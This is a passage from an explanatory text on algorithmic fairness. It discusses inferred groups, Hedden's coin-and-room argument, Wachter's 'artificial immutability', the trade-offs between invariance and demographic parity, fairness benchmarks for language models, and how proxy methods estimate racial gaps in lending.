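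The reason for the requirement is that the harms add up when people are treated badly for the same trait in many parts of life. Someone who loses a job because of race is likely to meet similar treatment from landlords, shops and the police, while someone who loses a job because of bushy eyebrows probably won't. Membership of an inferred group rarely affects how people are treated in so many settings. It may last only as long as one version of a model, and the members usually don't know that they belong to the group. In the celebrity photographs, two pictures of the same woman could even end up in different groups.

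Not everyone accepts the requirement. Khaitan thinks people can belong to a protected group without knowing it. Eidelson argues that refusing to hire people because of their eye colour would be discrimination whether or not eye colour matters in society, though he leaves open whether it would be wrongful. He points to an American law that stops employers and health insurers from using genetic information. The law protects people with a predisposition to some disease, though they are not a recognised social group and most of them have never faced stigma for it.

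Even a supporter of social salience can object to how an arbitrary group is treated. Moreau holds that denying basic goods to a random group may be wrong because it fails to treat its members as equals, although it would not be wrongful discrimination in the legal sense. Social salience therefore determines which kind of complaint people have, but they may have a complaint without it.

### People, coins and rooms

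Hedden (2021) asks in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* whether a gap between groups is ever enough to make a prediction unfair. Hedden's argument requires only one example of a perfectly fair predictor that still produces gaps.

In the example, each person gets a random coin and is then randomly assigned to one of two rooms. Each coin is biased and labelled with its true chance of landing heads. The predictor uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. It does not use the room, and no other method could be expected to do better. For simplicity, Hedden assumes the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels suggest.

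| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Labels on the coins | 12 say 0.75, 8 say 0.125 | 10 say 0.6, 10 say 0.4 |
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predictions of heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predictions of heads among coins that land heads | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Predictions of heads among coins that land tails | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The gap between the rooms is 0.1. The class-conditional gap is 0.3 for heads and 0.1, in the other direction, for tails. Unequal base rates cannot explain these gaps, because half the coins in each room land heads. The predictor makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there are closer to 50–50. It violates ten of the eleven statistical criteria that Hedden considers, including demographic parity and both halves of equalized odds, and satisfies only calibration within groups. If the predictor is fair, none of the ten criteria it violates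 can be necessary for fairness.

Hedden's rooms are more like inferred groups than like races or sexes, because they have no history and nobody identifies with them. A search for groups could also raise the gap between the rooms to 1, by putting everyone with a prediction of heads in one room and everyone else in the other, without making the predictor any less fair.

Hedden's argument addresses only whether an algorithm is unfair to people because of their group membership, and he accepts that real social groups differ from rooms. Race is a basis of historical oppression and influences the features that a model uses. A gap between races may therefore be evidence that an algorithm relies on race or something close to it, even though the gap itself is not the unfairness. How people came to have their features, or what someone does with the predictions, can also be unfair.

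Even calibration is disputed as a requirement of fairness. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen points out that we do not think a lack of calibration implies unfair bias in ordinary hiring, and finds it difficult to see why algorithms should be different.

### The reply that people are not coins

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, accept that Hedden's predictor is fair but argue that it does not resemble the predictors used in practice. In his example, the label on each coin describes that coin alone. A court cannot repeatedly release the same defendant to measure how often they reoffend, so a tool such as COMPAS bases its predictions on thousands of other defendants.

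They argue that this difference matters morally, and illustrate it with car insurance. One model sets a driver's premium from that driver's own record. Another uses the records of other people of similar age and gender, so the driver may pay more because of how those people drive. Several philosophers have argued that we have a duty to treat people as individuals, which the second model would violate. A strong enough benefit can outweigh this duty, or there may be too little information about the person to do anything else.

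So a statistical criterion could still matter. Suppose using other people's data raises the chance of preventing some serious harm from 60% to 80%. That benefit might justify the practice only if mistaken predictions burden different groups proportionately, and equalized odds might be what ensures this. If so, equalized odds would be necessary for fairness in such predictions, even though it is not necessary for coins.

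The philosophers Arneson and Levin reject the duty altogether and see nothing wrong with judging people by statistics. Schauer doubts that this differs from judging someone by their own record, which also requires generalising. Viganò and colleagues answer that generalising from one coin tossed a thousand times is different from generalising from a thousand coins each tossed once.

They conclude that Hedden has given no reason to dismiss any of the criteria for predictions based on other people. They do not claim to know which criterion is necessary. Their conclusion seems right, but the duty to treat people as individuals covers everyone whose prediction is based on other people's records, and it does not determine which groups ought to share the mistakes. If each label in Hedden's example had come from tossing a thousand other coins of the same make, it would still be hard to see why the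 difference between room A and room B should matter. For this reply to support a complaint about inferred groups, we need a separate reason to think that those groups matter.

### Wachter's case for groups that algorithms create

Wachter offers such a reason. Companies already sort people into groups such as dog owners, video gamers and "sad teens" to target advertisements or set prices. Other groups make no sense to anyone because an algorithm defines them by pixels, mouse movements or how often people use certain words. The Oxford Internet Institute's *AI creates unintuitive and unconventional groups to make life changing decisions*, a summary of Wachter's paper, gives the example of a job applicant who does worse because of their browser. Wachter calls all of these "algorithmic groups" and assumes that they do not correlate with any protected group. If they did, existing law on indirect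 discrimination could deal with them.

Otherwise the law offers little help. The European Court of Justice has refused to add grounds to those listed in the European Union's equality directives. It has held that obesity is covered only where it amounts to a disability, and that a combination of age and sexual orientation is not a separate ground.

Wachter then looks for another way to bring algorithmic groups under the law, but concedes that they do not fit the usual reasons for protecting a characteristic. Owning a dog is neither unchangeable, like race, nor a fundamental choice, like religion. It can't be dismissed as irrelevant either, because an algorithm uses it precisely when it correlates with something like job performance. Dog owners have suffered no historical oppression or stigma, and most algorithmic groups are not socially salient. Accounts of what makes discrimination wrong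 fit no better. Many focus on someone looking down on a group, but an algorithm can disadvantage dog owners without anyone judging their moral worth. If the law aims to narrow the gap between advantaged and disadvantaged groups, it may be impossible to tell which algorithmic groups are disadvantaged.

Wachter argues that the competing theories of equality are all meant to protect people's basic freedoms and their access to goods and services, so that people can plan their lives. For example, someone who wants to go to university knows that good grades are required and can work for them. Good criteria like this are stable, transparent and ethically acceptable, and have a sensible empirical connection with the decision. If a bank rejects someone because of a pattern of clicks, that person loses the same loan as someone rejected because of ethnicity, and is no more able to do anything about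 it.

This is the basis of what Wachter calls *artificial immutability*. A clicking pattern is not fixed at birth, but it is effectively immutable if the person does not know that it counts. Wachter names five sources of the problem: opacity, vagueness, instability, people joining such groups unknowingly and involuntarily, and the lack of any social concept for the groups. Under the traditional social salience argument, a group without a place in ordinary language has a weak claim to protection. Wachter instead sees the lack of a word for the group as part of what leaves its members unable to respond.

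Transparency would not be enough, because people may know about a criterion and still have no control over it. Wachter therefore wants a legal test of whether people can control the criteria used to judge them, and suggests reforms similar to a "right to reasonable inferences" in data protection law.

This argument is strong for decisions that use such groups, but it applies less easily to groups that an auditor discovers later. If a lender lowers people's scores because of their browser, belonging to that group affects how they are treated. If an algorithm instead groups together the people the lender misjudged, after the decisions were made, membership did not cause anything that happened to them. Some of them may have been treated badly, but the auditor has to look for the reason in how the lender decided.

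Wachter's argument also doesn't require equal rates. If a bank approved 40% of applicants with each of two clicking patterns, the inferred-group gap would be 0, but the bank could still be judging everyone by signals that they can neither see nor change. University admissions by grades produce a very large gap between students with good and bad grades, and that may be acceptable on Wachter's account.

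### Four kinds of discovered group

A discovered group can thus be an artefact of the search, a nuisance feature of the data, a proxy for a protected group, or a new group with its own claim to fair treatment. Someone who finds a gap between groups needs different evidence to establish each of these.

| Kind of group | Example | Evidence to look for | What a real gap would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
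| Artefact | A model's mistakes, or cases with wrong labels | The description fails on a large enough set of new cases, or a new run gives unrelated groups | Nothing about fairness |
| Nuisance | Pictures with an unusual background | The description holds, but has nothing to do with who the people are | The model may fail in other settings |
| Stand-in | A cluster made up mostly of women | Records of the protected attribute for at least some members | Possible discrimination against the protected group |
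| New group | Applicants who use a certain browser | The trait affects an important decision, and people cannot see or control it | A possible complaint on Wachter's account |

A large gap between groups does not show whom the groups represent. Among the ten loan applicants, the gap was large between groups with the same mix of women and men, so those groups could not have been proxies for sex. In the Dutch grant audit, the clusters of students had to be compared with outside information before anyone could say whom they represented. Wachter warns that a company could also define groups varied enough to conceal that its decisions mostly harm women.

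The boundaries also depend on the setting. Li and Xu note that hair length is not a legally protected attribute, but that ignoring it may still lead to unfairness between genders because hair length and gender are correlated. Similarly, the chest drains in the X-ray example would be only a nuisance if men and women had them equally often.

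## If the groups were the right ones, would equal predictions be fair?

Suppose an algorithm recovered a protected attribute perfectly, so that one inferred group contained all the women and the other all the men. The inferred-group gap would then measure departures from demographic parity, and the class-conditional gap would measure departures from equalized odds. Whether a model with invariant predictions across these groups treats women and men fairly depends on which kind of invariance it has and on why the groups differ. Some researchers have argued, roughly, that such a model is fair, and their experiments partly support this.

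### The case for invariance as fairness

Creager and colleagues linked the two fields formally by treating protected groups as environments. If the environments are women and men, and the representation is a score, invariant risk minimisation requires calibration within groups (which fairness researchers also call *sufficiency*). The correspondence is exact, but calibration does not require equal predictions, so a model can be calibrated for both sexes and still approve far more men than women.

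Adragna, Creager and colleagues argue more broadly in *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning* that fairness often amounts to robustness to changes in a sensitive attribute. On a white supremacist forum, mentions of ethnic minorities may be a good predictor of toxic comments, while on a more welcoming forum they predict very little. A moderation system that learned the link on the first forum would wrongly flag comments on the second, so making it more robust would also make it fairer.

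They tested this on comments from news sites, which annotators had labelled for toxicity and for the groups each comment was about. They built the environments from those labels instead of inferring them. In one training environment, 80% of comments fit a pattern in which toxic comments were about a chosen identity and harmless ones were not. The share was 90% in the other training environment and only 10% in the test data. The table compares ordinary training with invariant risk minimisation on the test data. The equalized-odds gap here is the average of the gaps for toxic and harmless comments.

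| Identity | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, invariant | Equalized-odds gap, ordinary | Equalized-odds gap, invariant | Parity gap, ordinary | Parity gap, invariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 48.2% | 58.1% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Muslim | 48.6% | 57.0% | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| LGBTQ | 55.7% | 60.5% | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Neurodiverse | 63.0% | 62.5% | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

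For three of the four identities, accuracy and equalized odds improved together. This supports the view that equal predictions across the right groups would be fair, although Adragna and colleagues chose the training settings partly by accuracy on the test data.

They also tried to find out what the invariant model had learned. The model did better than chance on the test data when they represented each comment by the sum of its word vectors, but its accuracy fell to 50% when they used the average, which removes most of the information about length. The invariant feature was therefore probably the length of the comment. A rule based on length may treat identities more equally, but someone whose harmless comment is removed because of its length has little reason to call the rule fair.

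Zhu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One Fits All*, make a bolder claim, and they make it for inferred groups. Their method, FairINV, trains graph neural networks, which make predictions about members of a network from their own features and those of their neighbours. It searches for groups with the same penalty as EIIL and repeats the search to get three different two-way splits. A new model then learns by minimising

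$$\mathrm{Var}(L_1, L_2, \dots) + \alpha\,\mathrm{Mean}(L_1, L_2, \dots),$$

where each $L_g$ is the average loss in one inferred group and $\alpha$ sets the weight of overall accuracy. According to Zhu and colleagues, invariance across these partitions implies that the model treats demographic groups equitably.

The first term pushes the losses towards equality, but a model can have equal losses for two groups and still treat them very differently. Suppose five of ten women and five of ten men would repay a loan. The model's only mistakes are rejecting two of the women who would repay and approving two of the men who would default. It is right about eight people in each group, so if it is equally confident about everyone, the losses are equal, even though it approves three women and seven men.

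The gaps did shrink in the experiments. On a dataset of German bank clients, the difference in positive predictions between women and men fell from 36.3 percentage points to 0.8. The F1 score, which combines the share of positive cases a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right, rose from 77.3% to 82.4%. But 700 of the 1,000 clients in the dataset are good risks, so a model that approved everyone would have an F1 score of 82.35% and no gap. FairINV's model may have approved nearly everyone, and so may several of the rival methods, which also scored about 82%.

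The claim that one training run works for every attribute also has exceptions. When Zhu and colleagues checked a single model against several attributes, it was sometimes slightly less fair than an ordinary model. They suspect that the inferred groups were unrelated to the attribute in those cases. For age in one social network, the ordinary model was very unfair and FairINV did not help.

### The price of equal rates

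Demographic parity has a cost that no method can avoid when base rates differ. For group $a$, let $\pi_a$ be the base rate, $r_a$ the rate of positive predictions and $e_a$ the error rate. The errors consist of a share $FP_a$ of the group that wrongly gets a yes and a share $FN_a$ that wrongly gets a no. Each wrong yes raises the rate of positive predictions above the base rate, and each wrong no lowers it, so

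$$|r_a - \pi_a| = |FP_a - FN_a| \le FP_a + FN_a = e_a.$$

The distance between the two base rates cannot exceed the length of a detour through the two prediction rates:

$$|\pi_0 - \pi_1| \le |\pi_0 - r_0| + |r_0 - r_1| + |r_1 - \pi_1| \le e_0 + |r_0 - r_1| + e_1.$$

Under demographic parity, the middle term is zero, which leaves

$$e_0 + e_1 \ge |\pi_0 - \pi_1|.$$

The predictions for the ten loan applicants in the first example meet this bound exactly. They satisfied demographic parity for sex, and the model was wrong about one of the four women and one of the six men. The two error rates add up to $\tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{6} = \tfrac{5}{12}$, which is also the difference between the base rates of $\tfrac{3}{4}$ and $\tfrac{1}{3}$.

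The bound limits only the sum of the errors. A lender could predict perfectly for women and make all its errors on men, or the reverse.

It also changes how the toxicity results look. In the test data, 10% of the comments about the chosen identity were toxic, compared with 90% of the others, so a perfect classifier would have a parity gap of 0.8. The invariant model for comments about Black people had a gap of only 0.024 and was right 58% of the time. With two groups of equal size, no classifier with a gap that small could be right more than about 61% of the time. Adragna and colleagues estimate that a model that fully ignored identity could reach 80%. If such a model misclassified a fifth of the toxic comments and a fifth of the harmless ones in both groups, its parity gap would be 0.48. The small parity gaps in the table are therefore not a success, and the result that matters is the improvement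 in equalized odds.

### The Dutch census experiment

Parikh and colleagues measured this drawback by deliberately changing base rates in five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. In the Dutch census data, where the task is to predict whether a person has a high-level occupation, 33% of the women and 63% of the men have one. They removed half of the women with such occupations, which lowered the women's base rate to about 20%.

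They then enforced invariance with *normalizing flows*, reversible transformations that reshape each group's data until the groups' distributions match. To check the result, they trained separate classifiers to predict a person's sex from the transformed data. The best classifier's area under the ROC curve was 0.77 after ordinary training and 0.52 after marginal alignment, where 0.5 is chance, so the invariance was close but not exact.

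| Training | Parity gap | Equalized-odds gap | Area under the ROC curve | Accuracy | Difference in how often a yes is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 82% | 0.27 |
| Marginal invariance | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.71 | 64% | 0.63 |
| Class-conditional invariance | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.89 | 81% | 0.34 |

Besides trading one gap for the other, as described earlier, marginal invariance made the model much worse at ranking people.

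The bound explains only part of the lost accuracy. With base rates of 0.20 and 0.62 and groups of equal size, it would still allow an accuracy of nearly 80%, but the model's accuracy was 64%. Parikh and colleagues also tried aligning only the final score instead of the whole representation. This raised the area under the curve from 0.71 to 0.81, with a parity gap of 0.006 and an equalized-odds gap of 0.26. A less drastic method can therefore recover about half of the lost ranking performance, but the two criteria still conflict.

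The apparent drop in the gap from 0.05 to 0.03 with class-conditional invariance is too small to rely on. In the paper's list of individual training runs, the class-conditional gaps are 0.06 to 0.07, slightly worse than with ordinary training. The improvement was much clearer on the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict high incomes. There the gap fell from 0.28 to 0.08.

Parikh and colleagues also added a training penalty on the difference between women's and men's average scores within each class. Strong enough penalties reduced this difference to zero, but the equalized-odds gap stayed at 0.06 to 0.08 because the scores still had different distributions around the same averages. Ahmed and colleagues' penalty has the same limit, even if the groups are exactly right.

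Parity can also disappear after training. Parikh and colleagues trained models on data with equal base rates, then tested them on data with increasingly unequal ones. The marginally invariant model's parity gap rose from 0.02 to 0.19. The class-conditional model's parity gap rose from 0.01 to 0.32, although its equalized-odds gap stayed small, at 0.05 at first and 0.03 at the end.

### Choosing between criteria that conflict

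Equalized odds has a drawback too, because approved applicants from different groups can repay at different rates. The earlier model approves 90% of those who would repay and 10% of those who would not, whatever their sex. With base rates of 0.75 for women and 0.33 for men, about 96% of the women it approves repay, but only 82% of the men. A lender who wanted approved women and men to repay at the same rate would have to accept unequal error rates, unless the model never wrongly approved anyone.

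The same conflict arises for scores. Parikh and colleagues use established results to show that, when base rates differ, scores cannot be both class-conditionally invariant and calibrated within groups, except in special cases such as perfect prediction. Calibrated scores can still produce equal error rates at a particular cut-off, so the conflict is less severe for yes/no decisions than for whole distributions of scores. Even so, pursuing invariance as Arjovsky and colleagues define it can mean giving up equalized odds.

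Class-conditional invariance can also hide differences that matter. Suppose most women with a disease have mild cases, while most men with it have severe ones. For scores to have the same distribution among sick women and sick men, a woman with a mild case would have to get the same score as a man with a more serious one. A doctor who used the score to decide whom to treat first would then treat people with equal needs differently because of their sex.

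Parikh and colleagues still see uses for invariance. Marginal invariance does little harm when base rates are nearly equal. A weak penalty can reduce the parity gap without forcing the distributions to match, and invariance can help a model adapt to a new setting without labels. Otherwise, they recommend class-conditional invariance or adjusting the cut-offs after training.

Their X-ray results show how a partial version can work. For edema (fluid in the lungs), marginal alignment reduced the parity gap between the sexes from 0.15 to 0.01 and the equalized-odds gap from 0.10 to 0.05, while the area under the curve fell only from 0.84 to 0.83. Sex was still partly recoverable from the representation. Parikh and colleagues suspect that earlier methods of this kind also succeeded because they removed only some of the demographic information. Marginal alignment also reduced the equalized-odds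 gap on COMPAS, from 0.15 to 0.11, so the pattern in the Dutch data does not hold for every dataset.

Their further claim that there is no reason to prefer marginal over class-conditional invariance is too strong. In *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) compare several ways data can arise and find that the right condition depends on the causes involved.

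In a photograph, the animal causes the pixels. If the background is linked to the animal only through where people took their pictures, class-conditional invariance is the right constraint. With product reviews, causation runs the other way, because the text affects whether readers vote a review helpful. Suppose two groups of reviews are equally well written, but some unrecorded influence gives one group more helpful votes. The model should ignore the resulting difference in base rates, so marginal invariance is the right constraint.

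The error bound still holds, but it counts every disagreement with the recorded label as a mistake. If Dutch employers had passed over qualified women, a model that predicted fewer high-level occupations for women would be accurate about the past. Someone who used it to decide whom to recruit would have good reason to accept some of those "errors". The arithmetic cannot show whether a difference in base rates reflects real needs, past discrimination or how the data were collected.

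### Equal performance can mislead too

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that equal model performance across groups, which might seem to avoid this choice, is also an unreliable sign of fairness. Even when the data are representative and the model is put to a use for which the most accurate prediction for everyone is also the fair one, the best possible model usually performs differently across groups.

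One of their causal graphs, called *covariate shift*, shows why. Some background factor makes a feature $X$ more common in one group than in another, and $X$ affects the outcome $Y$ in the same way for everyone:

$$A \leftrightarrow X \rightarrow Y.$$

The double arrow means that the group and the feature share an unrecorded cause, not that one causes the other. Once we know $X$, the group adds no information about $Y$.

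In a hypothetical example, $X$ is the severity of a patient's symptoms, and each group has 100 patients. The model predicts disease whenever the chance of disease is above one half.

| Symptoms | Chance of disease | Patients in group A | Patients in group B | Model's prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 10% | 50 | 50 | healthy | 90% |
| Moderate | 60% | 10 | 40 | disease | 60% |
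| Severe | 90% | 40 | 10 | disease | 90% |

The model does as well as can be expected from the symptoms and the group alone. It also satisfies demographic parity, since it predicts disease for 50 patients in each group. Yet its accuracy is 87% in group A and 78% in group B, and it wrongly predicts disease for 15% of healthy patients in A and 27% in B. These rates differ because group B has more patients whose symptoms are hard to interpret. Hedden's example of coins and rooms has the same structure, with the coin's label in place of the symptoms.

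Pfohl and colleagues propose adjusting for such differences. We can take all 200 patients and weight them so that their symptoms have the same mix as in group B. The expected accuracy is then

$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.78,$$

which equals the accuracy in group B. Nothing remains for group membership to explain. The same calculation for group A gives 0.87, again equal to the observed figure.

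Pfohl and colleagues point out a weakness in this check. Suppose a badly trained model predicts "healthy" for everyone with moderate symptoms. Its accuracy for those patients is 40% in both groups, so its overall accuracy is 85% in A and 70% in B. The adjusted difference is still zero, even though the model has an avoidable fault that harms B more. An auditor therefore needs to know whether the model predicts well before using the adjustment to excuse a gap.

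The result is different in a graph where the disease causes the symptoms and the groups differ only in how common the disease is. Any model that uses only the symptoms then satisfies equalized odds, however poor it is. The best model for each group would also use the group, because a cough is stronger evidence of a disease where the disease is common. This model would generally violate equalized odds, and the gap can be large.

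The causal structure is rarely known for real data, but the adjustment can still test whether group membership adds information. Pfohl and colleagues applied it to US census data, with groups based on race and ethnicity. Differences in the recorded features explained much of the variation in performance when the task was to predict high incomes. They explained less when the task was to predict public health insurance coverage, and including race or ethnicity improved those predictions for nearly every group.

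None of this helps if the labels are wrong. If clinics had missed half of the disease cases in group B, a model could match the records equally well in both groups and still underestimate the risk in B. Pfohl and colleagues emphasise that detecting this from the data requires some knowledge of how the bias arose.

### Language models and differences that ought to matter

A tester can check a language model for counterfactual invariance by changing the group mentioned in a question and comparing the answers, but it is much less clear that the answers should always be the same.

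In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 earlier fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 of them reward treating groups identically. A model could get a perfect score on these by ignoring group membership. But US law sometimes allows a synagogue to prefer a Jewish candidate for a leadership post, and a shop that bans headwear may have to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap.

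Wang and colleagues therefore wrote eight benchmarks with 2,000 questions each. In half of the questions, the correct answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them the same. Each question has three possible answers: one group, the other group, or neither. For the first half, they define *difference awareness* as

$$\frac{\text{answers that pick the correct group}}{\text{all answers}}.$$

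Random guessing scores one third, and a model that always treats the groups the same scores 0. A model could score well by always treating people differently, so a second measure checks that it distinguishes between groups only when it should. Wang and colleagues tested ten models and found that existing methods of reducing bias can make difference awareness worse.

Four of the benchmarks test facts, such as which religious groups could more reasonably seek asylum from a particular country. The other four depend on values. Their questions include who should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party and whether there should be a greater effort to increase the number of Black management analysts. People who reject the values behind the expected answers can reasonably reject the scores. Wang and colleagues accept this and advise against averaging the eight results into one number.

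In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) study full written answers instead of multiple choice. They built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they mention a Black or white person, or a woman or man. In 1,737 pairs the answers should be equivalent, as with cooking instructions. In 379 they should differ, as when someone asks for notable female or male filmmakers. In the remaining 466, such as requests for advice before a blind date, the answers may be equivalent or different.

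Demir and colleagues first examined ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a reward model scores each answer and the language model learns to write answers that score well. This made answers better overall but increased the differences between groups. The reward model was part of the cause. When they gave it the same answer under both prompts, it scored the version with the white person higher in 69% of comparisons and the version with the man higher in 74%.

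A constant preference of this kind has no effect on training, because the method only compares answers to the same prompt. But the reward model also scored each answer slightly higher when it was paired with the prompt that had produced it, which taught the language model to write differently for each group.

Their most successful remedy compares both sets of answers under the same prompt. Let $x$ be the prompt about a woman and $x'$ the prompt about a man, with answers $y$ and $y'$. A function $\tau$ swaps words such as "she" and "he", and $r$ is the reward. Training then adds a correction that aims to minimise

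$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}[r(x,\tau(y'))]\big)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathbb{E}[r(x',y')] - \mathbb{E}[r(x',\tau(y))]\big)^2.$$

The first term compares the scores of the answers written for the man with the scores they would have received if they had been for the woman, and the second does the same for the answers written for the woman. Different wording adds no penalty as long as the answers are equally good on average.

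This method had the best scores for written answers, but like the alternatives it only slowed the growth of group differences. Another method, which made the model's next-word probabilities similar for both prompts, did well on multiple-choice tests but much worse on written answers. In one example, the model using this second method described a female "change management executive" as a champion of gender inclusion and a male one as a manager with a more general focus.

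Demir and colleagues then trained a model on a mixture of prompts and applied the correction only where answers should be equivalent. Three other language models judged the results. Where answers should differ, the quality of the corrected model's answers stayed close to its starting level, while quality fell with ordinary reinforcement learning. But the corrected model did worse than the one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on Wang and colleagues' multiple-choice questions that call for different treatment. Both models ended up with the same gap on a separate test of yes/no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. The judges' scores are also noisy, since agreement between them was only fair after accounting for chance.

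The procedure depends on a judgement, for each request, about whether the person's group should matter. A language model assigned the labels under a policy that Demir and colleagues developed with domain experts, and positively framed requests counted as needing equivalent answers by default. Demir and colleagues describe these judgements as contestable and say this is why they will release the prompt pairs but not the rubrics for judging the answers.

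## What goes wrong when models are ranked by this gap?

A developer who has trained several models may want to deploy the one with the smallest gap. When the groups are inferred, the developer can end up choosing a model that treats people less equally. Suppose 400 people apply for loans, with 100 in each combination of sex and inferred group. Model 1 approves 70% of men and 30% of women, whatever their inferred group. Model 2 approves 65% of group 1 and 45% of group 2, whatever their sex.

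| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved among 100 men in group 1 | 70 | 65 |
| Approved among 100 men in group 2 | 70 | 45 |
| Approved among 100 women in group 1 | 30 | 65 |
| Approved among 100 women in group 2 | 30 | 45 |
| Gap between the inferred groups | 0 | 0.2 |
| Gap between men and women | 0.4 | 0 |

The ranking puts Model 1 ahead, although it approves men more than twice as often as women and Model 2 approves 55% of each.

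Comparing only people with the same true outcome does not fix this problem. Suppose half the people in each cell would repay. Model 1 approves 90% of the men who would repay and 50% of the men who would not, but only 50% and 10% of the corresponding women. Model 2 approves 85% of the people in group 1 who would repay and 45% of those who would not, compared with 65% and 25% in group 2. Within each outcome, the gaps are the same as those in the table. Both models are right about 70% of applicants, so accuracy cannot be used to choose between them.

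With four equal cells, the two gaps barely constrain each other. Their sum is the approval rate of men in group 1 minus that of women in group 2, which cannot exceed 1. Changing the signs in the same argument shows that the sizes of the two gaps add up to at most 1. An inferred-group gap of 0 therefore allows any gap between men and women, and an inferred-group gap of 0.2 allows a gap between men and women of up to 0.8.

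### When the inferred gap is informative

The inferred gap does carry information about the protected one if, within each inferred group, the model approves men and women at the same rate. Formally, the predictions are independent of the protected attribute $A$ given the inferred group $G$. Write $r_1$ and $r_2$ for the approval rates in the two inferred groups, and $q_a$ for the share of people with $A=a$ who are in group 1. Then

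$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a) = q_a r_1 + (1-q_a)\, r_2,$$

and subtracting the rate for women ($a=0$) from the rate for men ($a=1$) gives

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0) = (r_1 - r_2)(q_1 - q_0).$$

The protected gap is the inferred gap multiplied by the difference between the proportion of men who are in group 1 and the proportion of women who are. If 80% of men and 30% of women are in group 1, an inferred gap of 0.2 gives a protected gap of 0.1. When several models meet the condition on the same groups, they have the same multiplier, so ranking them by inferred gap is correct unless the multiplier is zero.

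Model 2 meets the condition, but its multiplier is zero because half of each sex is in group 1. Model 1 breaks the condition. In general, the protected gap also includes the average difference between men and women within the same inferred group, which accounts for all of Model 1's protected gap of 0.4.

Nobody can check the condition without the protected attribute, because the condition is about that attribute. Suppose a model approves 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 2, the groups are equally large, and group 1 is known to contain 75% of the men and 25% of the women. These approval rates are consistent with different gaps between men and women. If the predictions depend only on the inferred group, the model approves 55% of men and 45% of women, a gap of 0.1. If they depend only on sex, the model approves 70% of men and 30% of women, a gap of 0.4, which is larger than the gap between the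 inferred groups because each group includes both men and women.

Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2019) point out in *Fairness Under Unawareness* that the condition holds automatically if the groups preserve everything the model uses as input, because the attribute then has nothing left to add to the prediction. But a split into two groups reduces each person's record to a single yes or no, so a model usually has plenty of other information related to sex or race.

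Theoretical guarantees for learned groups have a similar limitation. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) proves a bound on how much worse training with the groups its algorithm learns can be than training with the true demographic groups. The bound depends on how different the two sets of groups are. This is reassuring if the two sets are close, but checking that requires the missing demographic attribute.

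### Proxies for a named attribute

Proxy inference at least estimates a named attribute, such as race. Chen and colleagues describe a method that American regulators used to estimate race from surname and address. Those estimates supported a $98 million fine against a car-loan company, but later studies found that such estimates tended to exaggerate racial gaps.

Chen and colleagues explain why with two hypothetical lenders. A high-income neighbourhood has 70 applicants of race a and 30 of race b, and a low-income neighbourhood has 30 of race a and 70 of race b. An investigator who knows only the addresses assigns everyone in the high-income neighbourhood to race a and everyone else to race b. The income-only lender approves everybody in the high-income neighbourhood and nobody in the other. The affirmative-action lender approves 70% of race a and 80% of race b in the high-income neighbourhood,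 and 20% and 30% in the low-income one.

| | Income-only lender | Affirmative-action lender |
|---|---|---|
| True gap between the races | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Gap after assigning a race by neighbourhood | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| Gap after weighting by probability of each race | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Gaps consistent with the data | exactly 0.40 | −0.14 to 0.94 |

Assigning each applicant a race by neighbourhood gives the gap between the neighbourhoods, which is far too large for both lenders. The weighted estimate, which Chen and colleagues propose, counts each high-income applicant as 70% race a and 30% race b. This is equivalent to the multiplication formula above, with neighbourhoods as the groups and a multiplier of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The estimate is exactly right for the income-only lender, who treats neighbours alike, but too high for the affirmative-action lender, who favours race b within each neighbourhood.

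The two methods erred in opposite directions on about 17 million American mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012. Assigning races by census tract overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants. Raising the probability cut-off for assigning a race from 0.5 to 0.9 made this worse and increased the share of applicants left out from 6.5% to 63%. The weighted method understated the gaps, because most people lived in tracts where lenders approved white applicants more often than their Black or Hispanic neighbours. The assignment method could err either way on the gap between white applicants and Asian or Pacific Islander applicants. A ranking of lenders could therefore change with the method or the cut-off.

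The last row of the table uses a method from Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*. They ask which gaps are possible when one dataset contains decisions and proxies, another contains proxies and the protected attribute, and nobody can link the individuals. For a given value $z$ of the proxy, the share of people who both belong to race a and get a yes has to satisfy

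$$\max(0,\; p_z + h_z - 1) \;\le\; P(A=a, \hat{Y}=1 \mid Z=z) \;\le\; \min(p_z, h_z),$$

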